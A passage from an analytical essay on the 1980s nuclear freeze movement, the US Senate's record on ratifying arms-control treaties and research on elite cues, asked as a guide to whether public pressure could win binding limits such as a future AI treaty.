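Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982. The White House helped to draft a rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner. The rival also used the word "freeze", but it would not have restrained new weapons until the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cut their arsenals to equal levels. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* counted 61 Senate sponsors for this version. A senator could therefore tell worried voters that he favoured a freeze and still support the president's programme.

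| Date | Who voted | What they voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 1982 | Senate Foreign Relations Committee | A resolution backing Reagan's proposed arms reductions, with no mention of a freeze | Passed 12–5 |
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replacing an immediate freeze with a freeze after reductions | Passed 204–202 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | A resolution for a mutual freeze, amended by Reagan's supporters | Passed 278–149 |
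| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Setting the freeze aside | Passed 58–40 |

The House changed its position between August 1982 and May 1983 partly because its membership had changed. The November elections removed 26 representatives inclined to support Reagan, though with unemployment above 10% the freeze was hardly the only reason. The resolution passed in May after 42 hours of debate over six days, but MacKay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, thought its importance purely symbolic. It could not bind the president, and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that Reagan's supporters had added a clause ending any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Reagan still rejected the resolution in a statement (Reagan Library, 1983) because he thought an immediate freeze would prevent a balance between the two arsenals.

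The Republican-majority Senate rejected the freeze outright. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) also reported that senators had signalled support for a "build-down", an alternative Reagan preferred.

The movement had planned to make the freeze an issue in the 1984 presidential election. The Democrats put it in their platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it. Reagan won 59% of the vote and 49 states. This suggests that the freeze had low salience, the political science term for how much an issue matters to voters when they choose a candidate. But Reagan had spent much of the year presenting himself as a peacemaker. Some voters who feared nuclear war may have returned to him because he seemed to have changed, in which case the movement had already had some effect before the election. The result alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

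By then the movement was weakening for other reasons too. News coverage fell sharply after 1983. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that September, which made it harder to argue for trusting Moscow. Maar also blames the movement's alliance with politicians who adopted its language and diluted its proposal. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with an older anti-nuclear organisation, and by the end of the decade it had largely disappeared from public view.

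### How the pressure reached the White House

In his doctoral dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, Knopf identified four ways a citizens' movement can affect policy. It can make a president fear the voters. It can break up agreement among politicians and experts, or change which side has a majority in Congress. It can supply ideas that some officials can use in arguments against others. And it can let a foreign government appeal directly to the American public, bypassing the president. The Reagan years provide evidence for all four, though its quality is uneven.

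Fear of the voters is the easiest motive to document. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another official, Red Cavaney, warned that it was likely to crowd almost everything except jobs out of public debate. Maar found these memos in Reagan's presidential library. The White House set up a group from several departments to counter the movement. Robert McFarlane said he chaired it and told its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. He remembered the freeze as a threat to Reagan's re-election and to congressional funding for new weapons. Wittner quotes him in a Boston Review article based partly on interviews with former officials.

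Santese traces one of the group's first recommendations to Reagan's speech at Eureka College on 9 May 1982, two months after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution. In the speech, Reagan proposed the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, or START, with an opening offer that each side cut its ballistic missile warheads by at least a third. Santese argues that Reagan had to make this proposal before completing the build-up he thought he needed to negotiate from strength, and Knopf also concludes that the freeze brought the talks forward. This seems likely, but it concerns only the timing of the talks, because Reagan had already announced START in the autumn of 1981, before the freeze had much influence in Washington. The delay after that announcement had helped the movement by leaving what Lowenthal and Freedman called "a void" for it to fill.

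Peterson reads many of the same White House papers more sceptically. In his account, officials treated the freeze as a problem for the next election and worked harder to limit the political damage than to reduce warheads. A December 1982 memo proposed using the issue of abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who had supported a freeze. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement, although the FBI found that the Soviet Union did not control it. The memos are strong evidence that the movement worried the White House but weaker evidence that it changed policy, because an administration can respond to worry with better publicity.

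Congress had more direct power over the president because it controlled the money. Reagan wanted a new land-based missile, the MX, which could carry ten warheads. In December 1982 Congress withheld the funds to build the first five until the administration found a convincing way to base them. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze movement with stimulating this rebellion, and wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons programme. But a Senate subcommittee had voted 9–0 in March 1982 to withhold money for much the same reason, and Lowenthal and Freedman describe the objections as unrelated to the freeze, so the MX would probably have been in difficulty without any demonstrations.

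Officials' responses to that difficulty are better evidence. McFarlane recalled that they needed political support to get the money, and that this required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". George Shultz, the secretary of state, warned Reagan after the 1984 election that Congress would not fund key weapons without meaningful negotiations. Congress eventually paid for only fifty MX missiles. The movement's allies could threaten the president with an ordinary majority in funding votes he could not avoid, whereas a treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate and a president willing to submit it.

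But Congress could also use this bargain to approve weapons. Twenty days after passing the freeze resolution, the House voted to support the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, which Reagan had appointed to rescue the MX missile. Reagan thanked members of both parties in a statement (Reagan Library, 1983). Maar takes the two votes as proof that much of the support for a freeze in Congress was rhetorical. Members who wanted to look both concerned and tough could easily vote for a non-binding freeze and then for a missile.

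The "zero option" on missiles in Europe, which Reagan announced in November 1981, is an example of officials borrowing an idea from protesters for their own purposes. On the evening of the announcement, Richard Burt of the State Department told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed it, was unsympathetic to arms control. Several officials later said they had expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have let the American deployment go ahead with less public opposition. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, hesitated at first because he feared the Soviets would accept.

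Knopf treats the zero option as a result of European pressure, and the timing supports him. In November 1981 the freeze was still a fairly small movement in the United States, and Santese finds that the administration worried more about protest in Europe until at least the end of that year. The zero option is therefore good evidence that protest can bring an idea into negotiations, but much weaker evidence that Americans could influence their own government.

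Soviet leaders also appealed to the American public. The Soviet test suspension of 1958 pushed Eisenhower towards talks, and in March 1982, while Reagan was rejecting a freeze, Leonid Brezhnev halted new missile deployments in European Russia. Reagan's officials complained that the Soviet government could appeal to American voters while nobody could put similar pressure on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) still makes this objection to disarmament campaigns.

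*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) used a statistical analysis with several variables, supported by case studies, to explain when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks across the whole Cold War. Protest against nuclear weapons was a significant factor, which makes it harder to dismiss the Reagan case as a coincidence. But American presidents made only a limited number of such decisions, and the result concerns willingness to talk, which falls far short of accepting a limit.

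### Other explanations for Reagan's turn

Reagan may have needed less pushing than his critics thought. As an actor in 1945 he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and some recent historians present his presidency as a long effort to abolish them. His private convictions, unlike pressure from the freeze movement, explain why he went further than the movement asked. In a January 1984 speech he endorsed eliminating all nuclear weapons, which alarmed many of his own officials. The freeze would have left both arsenals in place until later negotiations reduced them.

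Reagan's convictions do not explain the timing, because he also held them in 1981, when he filled his administration with opponents of arms control and was in no hurry to negotiate. In the autumn of 1983 he told Shultz that if "arms control remains an issue" he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that he was thinking about both politics and his own hopes. Knopf suggests that the movement helped draw out a latent side of Reagan, which seems about right. That also makes the case a poor guide to how a president without such sympathies would respond.

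Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival is a good explanation for why arms talks that had achieved very little began to produce results. He became Soviet leader in March 1985, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. But his arrival cannot explain why Reagan's administration had proposed talks in 1982 or why the president had softened his tone by January 1984, because both came before Gorbachev took power.

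By that time the American movement had faded, and Peterson criticises Wittner for giving it credit without acknowledging that it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. Wittner argues that the movement influenced policy indirectly. Gorbachev met Western activists and took up some of their ideas. When he accepted the outline of the zero option in 1987, American officials found that they could not easily abandon an offer they had made partly for show and defended in public for years. Shultz thought that retreating from it would be "political dynamite". This outcome depended, however, on a Soviet leader whom nobody in 1981 had expected.

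Reagan's supporters credit his military build-up. George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992 that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had brought peace. Wittner replies that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that the build-up had intimidated them. He also points out that when Congress blocked the building of more MX missiles, Shultz became keener to negotiate, because the Soviet Union was far ahead in large land-based missiles.

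The argument for the build-up is stronger in the case of the missiles in Europe. The United States began deploying them in late 1983 despite the protests, and the INF Treaty later removed them in exchange for the Soviet ones. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, American negotiators would have had much less to trade. To some extent, the two sides also answer different questions. Wittner's evidence is mostly about why American officials came to want an agreement, while the argument for the build-up is mostly about why Soviet officials accepted one.

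Allied governments also pressed for talks. In 1981 Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, urged Reagan to negotiate, and Kenneth Adelman, who directed the American arms control agency, remembered West European governments as "scared to death" of their own voters. These governments had leverage because the American missiles were to be based on their soil, and the Dutch government put off its decision until 1985. Wittner counts all this as public pressure because protest had frightened the allies. That is fair as evidence that protest matters, but the allies' large share of the pressure doesn't show that a leading power's own citizens can restrain it.

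Pressure could also produce a new weapons programme. On 23 March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research project for a shield against nuclear missiles. He said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", language the freeze movement might have used. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous July that such technology would be an effective reply to supporters of a freeze. Reagan had his own reasons for liking the idea, so SDI was not simply a trick. But it gave worried people another hope of safety, one that required no agreement with the Soviet Union. Activists also found it hard to organise against a research project. After September 1984 Gallup stopped asking about the freeze, and pollsters turned to SDI.

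People at the time disagreed about whether the administration had co-opted the peace movement or the other way around. Terry Dolan, a conservative campaigner, complained in July 1982 that the movement had "co-opted the administration" by getting it to talk about arms control at all. He was wrong about policy in the short run, since the government went on building weapons. He was closer to the truth about what was being debated, and a president who keeps telling voters he wants to get rid of nuclear weapons gives them a standard by which to judge him.

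### What the pressure won

The movement's most visible achievement was a change in the Reagan administration's tone. Members of the administration had talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. In April 1982, five weeks after the freeze resolution reached the Senate, Reagan began to say that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He and Gorbachev repeated the phrase in a joint statement in 1985. The documents on how to answer the freeze strongly suggest that the timing was deliberate. Such statements commit a government to little, but they probably made later negotiations easier to defend at home.

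It is also reasonable to give the movement partial credit for bringing forward the START proposal and for some of the administration's later flexibility. In March 1983 Reagan modified the zero option and offered to let each side keep some missiles in Europe for the time being, but Shultz had pressed him to do so mainly for the sake of the allies. During the 1984 campaign Mondale attacked Reagan for never having met a Soviet leader, and Reagan soon received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House. The meeting looks like a response to electoral pressure, though it produced no agreement.

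The movement did not get a freeze. Testing, production and deployment all continued through Reagan's presidency. His administration never proposed a freeze to the Soviet Union, and no law or treaty required one. Wittner argues that the campaign nevertheless achieved its aims, because by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying new nuclear weapons. This gives the campaign too much credit. By the early 1990s the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union was collapsing or gone, so both governments had reasons to stop that had little to do with a campaign from 1982.

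The test ban remains the better example of a binding limit. The public feared something the government could tolerate giving up, the president wanted the treaty, and the military supported it in return for concessions. The freeze would have required the government to give up much more, and the president opposed it. About 70% of the public supported it in polls, as did a majority of the House. In the Senate, 40 members voted to keep it alive and two did not vote, so a resolution with no legal force could have had at most 42 votes, while a treaty would have needed 67.

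## The case that ratification blocks restraint: treaties in the US Senate

People who expect ratification to block a binding limit would call the freeze's failure in the Senate typical. They argue that a movement can persuade the public, the president and most of the Senate, and still lose because 34 senators vote no and few voters will punish them for it. *The politics of arms control treaty ratification*, a collection of case studies from the Henry L. Stimson Center, starts from the hypothesis that the politics of ratification can matter as much as the negotiations. It cites the Treaty of Versailles and SALT II as diplomatic work lost because the Senate never gave its consent.

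### Why blocking a treaty costs so little

The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators and had about 7% of the American population in the 2020 census. Their senators don't vote as a bloc (those from Vermont and Wyoming seldom agree), so no real coalition looks like this. But a clear majority can still lose, as in December 2012, when the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people and the convention failed.

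Senators who might join the blocking minority can also bargain over their votes. A president who is sure of a simple majority must still make special concessions to win the rest of the two-thirds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001). These senators can therefore have more influence over a treaty, or over later policy, than colleagues who supported it from the start.

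A committee chairman can single-handedly delay a treaty to win concessions on other issues. START II, a treaty to cut American and Russian long-range nuclear warheads, waited for most of 1995 while Jesse Helms, who chaired the Committee on Foreign Relations, argued with Bill Clinton's administration about reorganising the State Department. After they settled the dispute, the committee approved the treaty 18–0 and the Senate approved it 87–4. Helms and the Senate's leaders also used the Chemical Weapons Convention to make Clinton promise to submit other arms agreements to the Senate. The convention reached the Senate floor with 33 conditions attached, and senators removed only five.

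Voters rarely punish senators for opposing treaties. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), argue that treaties hardly ever affect approval ratings or decide elections. They cite the International Criminal Court, which senators kept opposing although about 70% of Americans still supported it in 2012. A State Department official told an interviewer that "treaties don't have a constituency". The study relies on examples and did not test how people vote, but the 1984 election is consistent with its argument.

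### Versailles, 1919–20

The Treaty of Versailles, which Woodrow Wilson had negotiated himself in Paris, made peace with Germany and created the League of Nations. Article 10 committed the League's members to protect one another against aggression, and opponents said this would hand the American government's power over war to the League's Council. The Senate had 96 members, 47 of them Democrats, so Wilson needed at least 17 Republicans if everyone voted. The Republicans known as Irreconcilables would not join the League on any terms. The Reservationists, led by Henry Cabot Lodge, the chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations, wanted changes first.

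In September 1919 Wilson appealed past the senators to the public, touring the country to rouse support for a treaty without reservations, partly to avoid having to renegotiate it, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. His health failed before the end of the month, and he had to stop. Roads to the Great War (2023), a history blog, reports that 32 state legislatures passed resolutions in favour of the treaty, more than would endorse the nuclear freeze in the 1980s. There were no reliable opinion polls, so nobody knows how many voters wanted the treaty or whether they cared about the reservations.

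The full Senate took up the treaty on 16 September. Lodge failed to amend the text but attached 14 reservations to the resolution of ratification. The resolution, whose text is in *The Senate and the League of Nations* (1919), also barred American ratification from taking effect until at least three of the four main allied powers had accepted the reservations in writing. On 15 November the Senate voted to cut off debate for the first time. Four days later it rejected the treaty with Lodge's reservations by 39 to 55, and then without any reservations by 38 to 53, according to the Senate's own history of the fight. Wilson had urged Democrats to vote against Lodge's version, and most did, alongside the Irreconcilables.

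The Senate voted again on 19 March 1920. Roughly half of the Democrats now defied Wilson and voted for the treaty with reservations. The vote was 49 to 35 in favor, seven votes short of ratification (New York Times, *Senate Defeats Versailles Peace Treaty with a Vote of 49 to 35*, 1920).

In March 1920 a majority of senators voted for the treaty and a minority stopped it, which fits the blocking view. But most of the 35 votes against came from Democrats who were following Wilson. If seven of them had switched, the vote would have been 56–28, exactly two-thirds. The Senate would probably have accepted a version of the treaty that Wilson refused. Even with the two-thirds rule, the Irreconcilables needed his help to block it.

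Wilson hoped that the 1920 election would be a "solemn referendum" on the League. Warren Harding, a Republican senator who had voted for Lodge's version and against Wilson's, won about 60% of the popular vote. The election was also about other issues, but there is no sign that voters punished the treaty's opponents. Later judgements have been harsher. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* ranks the decision fifth among the worst in American foreign policy.

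### SALT II, 1979–80

The Senate never voted on SALT II. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. It set equal limits for the two countries, which Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists as 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry several independently aimed warheads.

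Critics called SALT II a "sellout" that left the Soviet Union free to build weapons the text did not mention, while many supporters of arms control thought it did too little to slow the arms race (*Carter and Brezhnev sign the SALT II treaty*). The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* describes how Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, decided to support the treaty despite receiving many letters and petitions against it from West Virginia, his home state. People who write to senators are not a representative sample of the public, but the mail suggests that Byrd was more willing to support the treaty than his constituents were.

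Three committees held hearings. In November the Committee on Foreign Relations recommended the treaty, with 2 reservations and 18 statements and understandings. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the floor debate. The White House said that he still thought ratification was in the national interest but that the invasion made it "inappropriate at this time".

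A press report from that January, now in the CIA's online archive, described senators and officials as divided over whether the treaty was already moribund before the invasion. Senator Bob Dole, a Republican, called it "dead for 1980", while White House officials still hoped for a vote that year. The Senate never voted on the treaty, so the question can't be settled, but the treaty's supporters had still not brought it to the floor more than six months after the signing, which suggests they were unsure of 67 votes.

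Opponents of SALT II only had to delay it until something happened abroad that made it hard to defend. Any treaty with a rival faces this risk, which grows with every month in committee. Ronald Reagan, who had criticised SALT during the 1980 campaign, won 489 electoral votes and never asked the Senate to consider the treaty.

SALT II still had some effect without ratification. In 1982 Reagan said that the United States would not undercut the SALT limits as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He did so partly because many members of Congress had urged him to observe the limits. Because they were not binding, this voluntary restraint lasted only as long as the president wanted it to, and Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986. The Senate returned the treaty to the president in October 2000, 21 years after receiving it.

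### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would outlaw all nuclear test explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. It should have been an easy limit for a leading power to accept. The United States had carried out more tests than any other country and had not tested since 1992, so a worldwide ban would have preserved its lead in knowledge about nuclear weapons without stopping anything it was doing.

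The public strongly favoured ratification. In June 1999 the Mellman Group, which usually worked for Democrats, and Wirthlin Worldwide, which usually worked for Republicans, found 82% support. Vice President Al Gore said that the treaty had "the overwhelming support of the American people". These polls are good evidence of which side people took, but much weaker evidence that people would have voted on the issue or that many of them knew the treaty was before the Senate.

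Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 and submitted it a year later. Helms refused to act on it for two years because he wanted the Senate to deal first with changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, both of which he opposed. In the summer of 1999 Democrats demanded hearings and a vote, and some threatened to hold up other business. At the end of September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them a vote within about two weeks. By then Senator Jon Kyl had spent months quietly collecting commitments against the treaty, and its opponents had more than the 34 votes they needed to block it. AIP (1999) observed that a majority party can schedule votes when the count favours it.

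Clinton began his public campaign for the treaty barely a week before the vote. On 6 October he held what the Arms Control Association called a pep rally at the White House, with present and past chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and some of the 32 Nobel laureates in physics who had endorsed the treaty. By then its supporters were mainly trying to avoid a vote. Sixty-two senators asked to postpone it, including Republicans such as John Warner who opposed the treaty as written. But the Senate had scheduled the vote by unanimous consent, and a few determined opponents refused to let it be postponed. International Information Programs' *Senators Still Seek Way Out as CTBT Vote Nears* (1999) describes the "feverish backstage efforts" of 12 October. A deal to postpone the treaty until 2001 collapsed the next day, and Lott's side won a procedural vote by 55 to 45.

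That evening the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 to 51. Four Republicans voted for it, and Byrd, the only Democrat who did not support it, voted "present" (USIS Washington File, *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1999). *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999) reports that this was the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had voted down an arms control agreement.

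Opponents said that other countries could cheat without detection and that the United States might one day need tests to keep old warheads reliable. International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999) found that these opponents still wanted the country to continue its own halt in testing, but without a binding obligation to do so. This may have been a reasonable position for anyone who thought circumstances could change, but it is discouraging for people who want a binding limit, because the Senate rejected one that would have required almost no change in behaviour.

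The treaty did not win even a simple majority, though its defeat is often blamed on the two-thirds rule. The rule may have encouraged Kyl by making 34 votes a realistic target, but it can't explain the other 17 votes against. The Joint Chiefs backed a test ban in 1963, and military leaders did so again in 1999. Most Republicans voted for the 1963 treaty, which their party's leader supported, and nearly all voted against the 1999 treaty, which their leader opposed. This comparison suggests that party leaders mattered more than the generals or the polls.

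A year later George W. Bush, who opposed the treaty, won the presidency. The Republicans lost seats in the Senate, but the test ban played little part in the campaign.

### The votes on other security treaties

These defeats are exceptions. The main votes on security treaties since 1919 show far more approvals than rejections.

| Year | Treaty | For–against | President's party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
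| 1919 | Versailles, with reservations | 39–55 | Democratic | Rejected |
| 1919 | Versailles, without reservations | 38–53 | Democratic | Rejected |
| 1920 | Versailles, with reservations | 49–35 | Democratic | Rejected |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 80–19 | Democratic | Approved |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | 88–2 | Republican | Approved |
| 1978 | Panama Canal treaties (same count on each) | 68–32 | Democratic | Approved |
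| 1980 | SALT II | No vote | Democratic | Set aside at the president's request |
| 1988 | INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | 93–5 | Republican | Approved |
| 1991 | Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 90–4 | Republican | Approved |
| 1992 | START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 93–6 | Republican | Approved |
| 1996 | START II | 87–4 | Democratic | Approved |
| 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention | 74–26 | Democratic | Approved |
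| 1999 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 48–51 | Democratic | Rejected |
| 2010 | New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 71–26 | Democratic | Approved |

No treaty in the table received more than six votes against under a Republican president. Under Democratic presidents, every treaty that came to a vote received at least 19 votes against, except START II, which George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had signed. Conservatives were the most likely to oppose these treaties, and a Republican president could usually win most of their votes.

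The easy approvals are also weaker evidence that a leading power will accept limits than they seem, because several of the treaties required the United States to give up little. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, twelve years before the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. Senators have been much more willing to approve a limit that takes more from the rival, or that repeats a decision the country has already made, than one that requires giving up something the armed forces still want. The 1963 test ban treaty came closest to requiring such a sacrifice, but it let the laboratories keep testing underground.

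New START won the support of 71 senators, but only because 13 Republicans joined the Democrats. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) attributes its success partly to Barack Obama's decision to wait until after the 2010 midterm elections, which gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to break with their party. This makes the treaty an awkward example of public pressure working, since it passed when senators were less exposed to voters.

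### Treaties that never reach a vote

By 1999 the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. That is a rejection rate of about 1.4%. The Congressional Research Service says that, apart from Versailles, rejections had seldom had a major effect on foreign policy, though it wrote this only about a year after the test ban vote. These figures make the Senate look like a poor explanation for the lack of binding limits.

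The usual reply is that presidents do not submit treaties that would fail. The Kyoto Protocol is the best-known example. On 25 July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Byrd and the Republican Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed any climate agreement that set new limits for developed countries without also committing developing countries to limits in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The protocol completed that December set targets only for the richer countries, not for China or India. Clinton's administration signed it in November 1998 but said it would not send it to the Senate until important developing countries participated meaningfully. Those countries did not, and no president has submitted it.

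Kyoto therefore does not count as a rejection, although the Senate had made ratification practically impossible before the text existed. The Senate was less hostile than the 95 votes suggest, because John Kerry and other senators who wanted a climate treaty also voted for the resolution, which they could treat as advice to the negotiators. Byrd and Hagel objected to a treaty that limited the United States while exempting its competitors. An AI treaty that bound China equally would meet that objection, but not the worry about the American economy.

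Clinton did much the same with a 1997 agreement that named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. Some senators wanted him to submit the agreement so they could defeat it and help nullify the whole treaty. The Senate made him promise to submit it as a condition of approving an unrelated agreement. The Congressional Research Service found that he had still not done so by November 2000.

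Kelley and Pevehouse tried to count the treaties that rejection figures leave out. They listed 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent, including those that presidents never submitted. About a quarter remained unratified, a far higher failure rate than 1.4%, though the two figures cover different treaties and periods.

The same data also limit the reply, because presidents had submitted 320 of the 352 treaties (91%), so most of the unratified ones had reached the Senate and stalled there. Presidents seem to hold back only a small minority of the treaties they sign, though these may be the most important ones. Nobody can count the agreements that a president declined to negotiate because the Senate would never have accepted them.

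Some treaties have the necessary support and no determined opponents but still stall because other business takes up the Senate's time. Kelley and Pevehouse give the example of the Law of the Sea convention, which successive presidents have listed as a priority and more than two-thirds of the Senate at times seemed to support. The Senate can vote to end debate, but Senator Richard Lugar complained in 2009 that leaders of both parties were reluctant to spend the days this would take. Far fewer than the 34 senators needed to vote a treaty down can therefore stop one by drawing out the debate. This strengthens the case that ratification blocks restraint, but it also suggests a remedy, because leaders would presumably find time for a treaty that voters cared about.

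### What the statistical studies add

Statistical work on Senate treaty votes mostly confirms that ideology matters. Auerswald and Maltzman (2003) found that conservatives were more likely to add reservations to treaties after the Second World War. DeLaet and Scott (2006) found that conservatives were less likely to vote for arms control treaties between 1960 and 2001. Krutz and Peake (2009) modeled how long treaties wait for consent, using senators' ideological scores estimated from roll-call votes. They found that a third of the senators or the committee's chairman could block a treaty, depending on their ideology, and that conservative chairmen delayed consent. Kelley and Pevehouse report all these results in their review of earlier work.

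Kelley and Pevehouse estimated what delays treaties, both before the president submits them and once they reach the Senate. Presidents took longer to submit treaties when the committee chairman was more conservative, as one would expect if they were avoiding a fight. Less obviously, they also took longer when their own party was stronger in Congress. The predicted wait before submission was nearly three years longer if the president's party held 50% of the seats instead of 35%. Kelley and Pevehouse suggest that a president with a friendly Congress would rather spend its time on domestic laws. A movement that helped to elect a sympathetic president and Congress could therefore see its treaty delayed while they worked on health care and taxes.

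They also found that the Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in other years. If senators feared that voters would punish them over treaties, they would probably have avoided treaties before an election. The numbers fit the claim that most voters do not pay attention to treaties.

These results apply best to ordinary treaties. The data exclude bilateral agreements such as SALT II and the INF Treaty, and an AI treaty with China might also be bilateral. It would certainly get more attention than most treaties in the data.

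Party seems to have become more important than ideology alone would explain. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* uses historical evidence and estimates of senators' positions to argue that polarisation and elections best explain the opposition to New START. *Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, coding each possible cause as present or absent and looking for the combinations that go with each outcome. It finds that conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate contributed to the decline of American arms control after the Cold War, but only together with other factors. The method can't show much more than that with 24 cases and several possible causes.

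### Going around the Senate

Presidents have responded to the difficulty of ratification partly by using treaties less. Executive agreements made up 63.6% of American international agreements between 1889 and 1939 and 94.3% between 1939 and 1989, according to figures from Krutz and Peake's book cited in The Daily Signal's *History Shows Obama Doesn't Need Congress to Seal Iran Deal*. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012), in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making*, found that in his first three years Obama used treaties far less often than earlier presidents. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) write that treaties have come to "a near halt", while presidents still make hundreds of binding executive agreements a year.

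The growth of executive agreements does not prove that presidents were escaping hostile senators. In *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements*, Krutz and Peake mostly argue that the arrangement suits both branches, because the government has far more international business than the Senate could handle as treaties, and presidents have still sent it most of the important commitments. This is persuasive for the routine agreements that make up most of the total. It is less persuasive for the Obama years, when the number of treaties fell as the parties moved further apart.

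Arms control is the main exception to the trend, because the Senate has insisted on treaties. In 1996 the Clinton administration wanted both houses to approve changes to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe by ordinary legislation. Senate leaders refused and tied the matter to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Clinton submitted the changes as a treaty in April 1997. The Senate approved them unanimously the next month, so its leaders were apparently defending the Senate's power more than opposing the changes.

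In 2015 Barack Obama agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. He did not ask the Senate to approve the deal as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Senator Marco Rubio said that agreements made outside the treaty process, especially with Iran, were "very likely to vanish with the election of a new president" (Roll Call, *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most*, 2022).

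## The case that leaders shape opinion, towards limits or towards a race

Every president needs a two-thirds Senate vote to ratify a treaty, but Democratic presidents have found it much harder to get. People who hold the third view would attribute this to which president was asking. They think most voters and many senators know too little about arms agreements to judge the terms, and so rely on elite cues, which are signals from politicians, parties or experts they trust. If they are right, the prospects for an AI limit depend heavily on which leaders endorse it, and the same public might back a race if those leaders wanted one.

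### When people follow leaders

The political scientist John Zaller developed the standard account of elite cues, in which people adopt the views of elites because studying an issue takes time. When politicians agree, well-informed people tend to support government policy, and when politicians divide, people follow those who share their leanings. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, point out that experiments have given conflicting results. In one about a hypothetical American intervention in South Korea, party cues changed people's views, while information about casualties had no significant effect. In another, an endorsement by economists with Nobel Prizes raised support for trade. These results suggest that people care who is speaking but will also listen to an expert with no party label.

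Guisinger and Saunders suspected that the issues themselves explained the difference. They ran nine experiments of similar design on subjects including the rise of China, climate change, international institutions and the use of force. Participants read a short description of the issue. Some also read an opinion common among experts, which the researchers attributed to nonpartisan, Republican or Democratic experts.

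The results depended on what people thought beforehand. When many people did not already share the experts' view and the parties' supporters were not far apart, every version of the message moved opinion towards that view, even when the experts came from the other party. When the parties' supporters were already divided, people resisted experts not linked to a party and responded only to partisan messages, which could widen the division.

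This suggests that scientists who want AI limits can persuade voters of both parties only until party leaders take opposite sides. That is an inference, because Guisinger and Saunders compared different issues at one moment rather than following one issue as it became partisan. The results also suggest that when an endorsement appears to fail, the reason may be that nearly everyone who could agree already does.

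Other experiments disagree about how much room leaders have. Alley (2023) divided each party's supporters into wings by their attitudes to isolationism and military force, then tested cues about alliances. Leaders had extensive influence over their own supporters, though some people held rigid views. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes work by Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff, who ask why the public disagrees with its leaders so often if it only repeats what they say. They argue that people may lack information but still have principles, and in their experiments cues from social peers were at least as strong as cues from politicians. That finding is encouraging for a mass movement. The nuclear freeze spread through town meetings, where people could see how their neighbours voted, before any national leader took it up.

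### How officials argued against a nuclear ban

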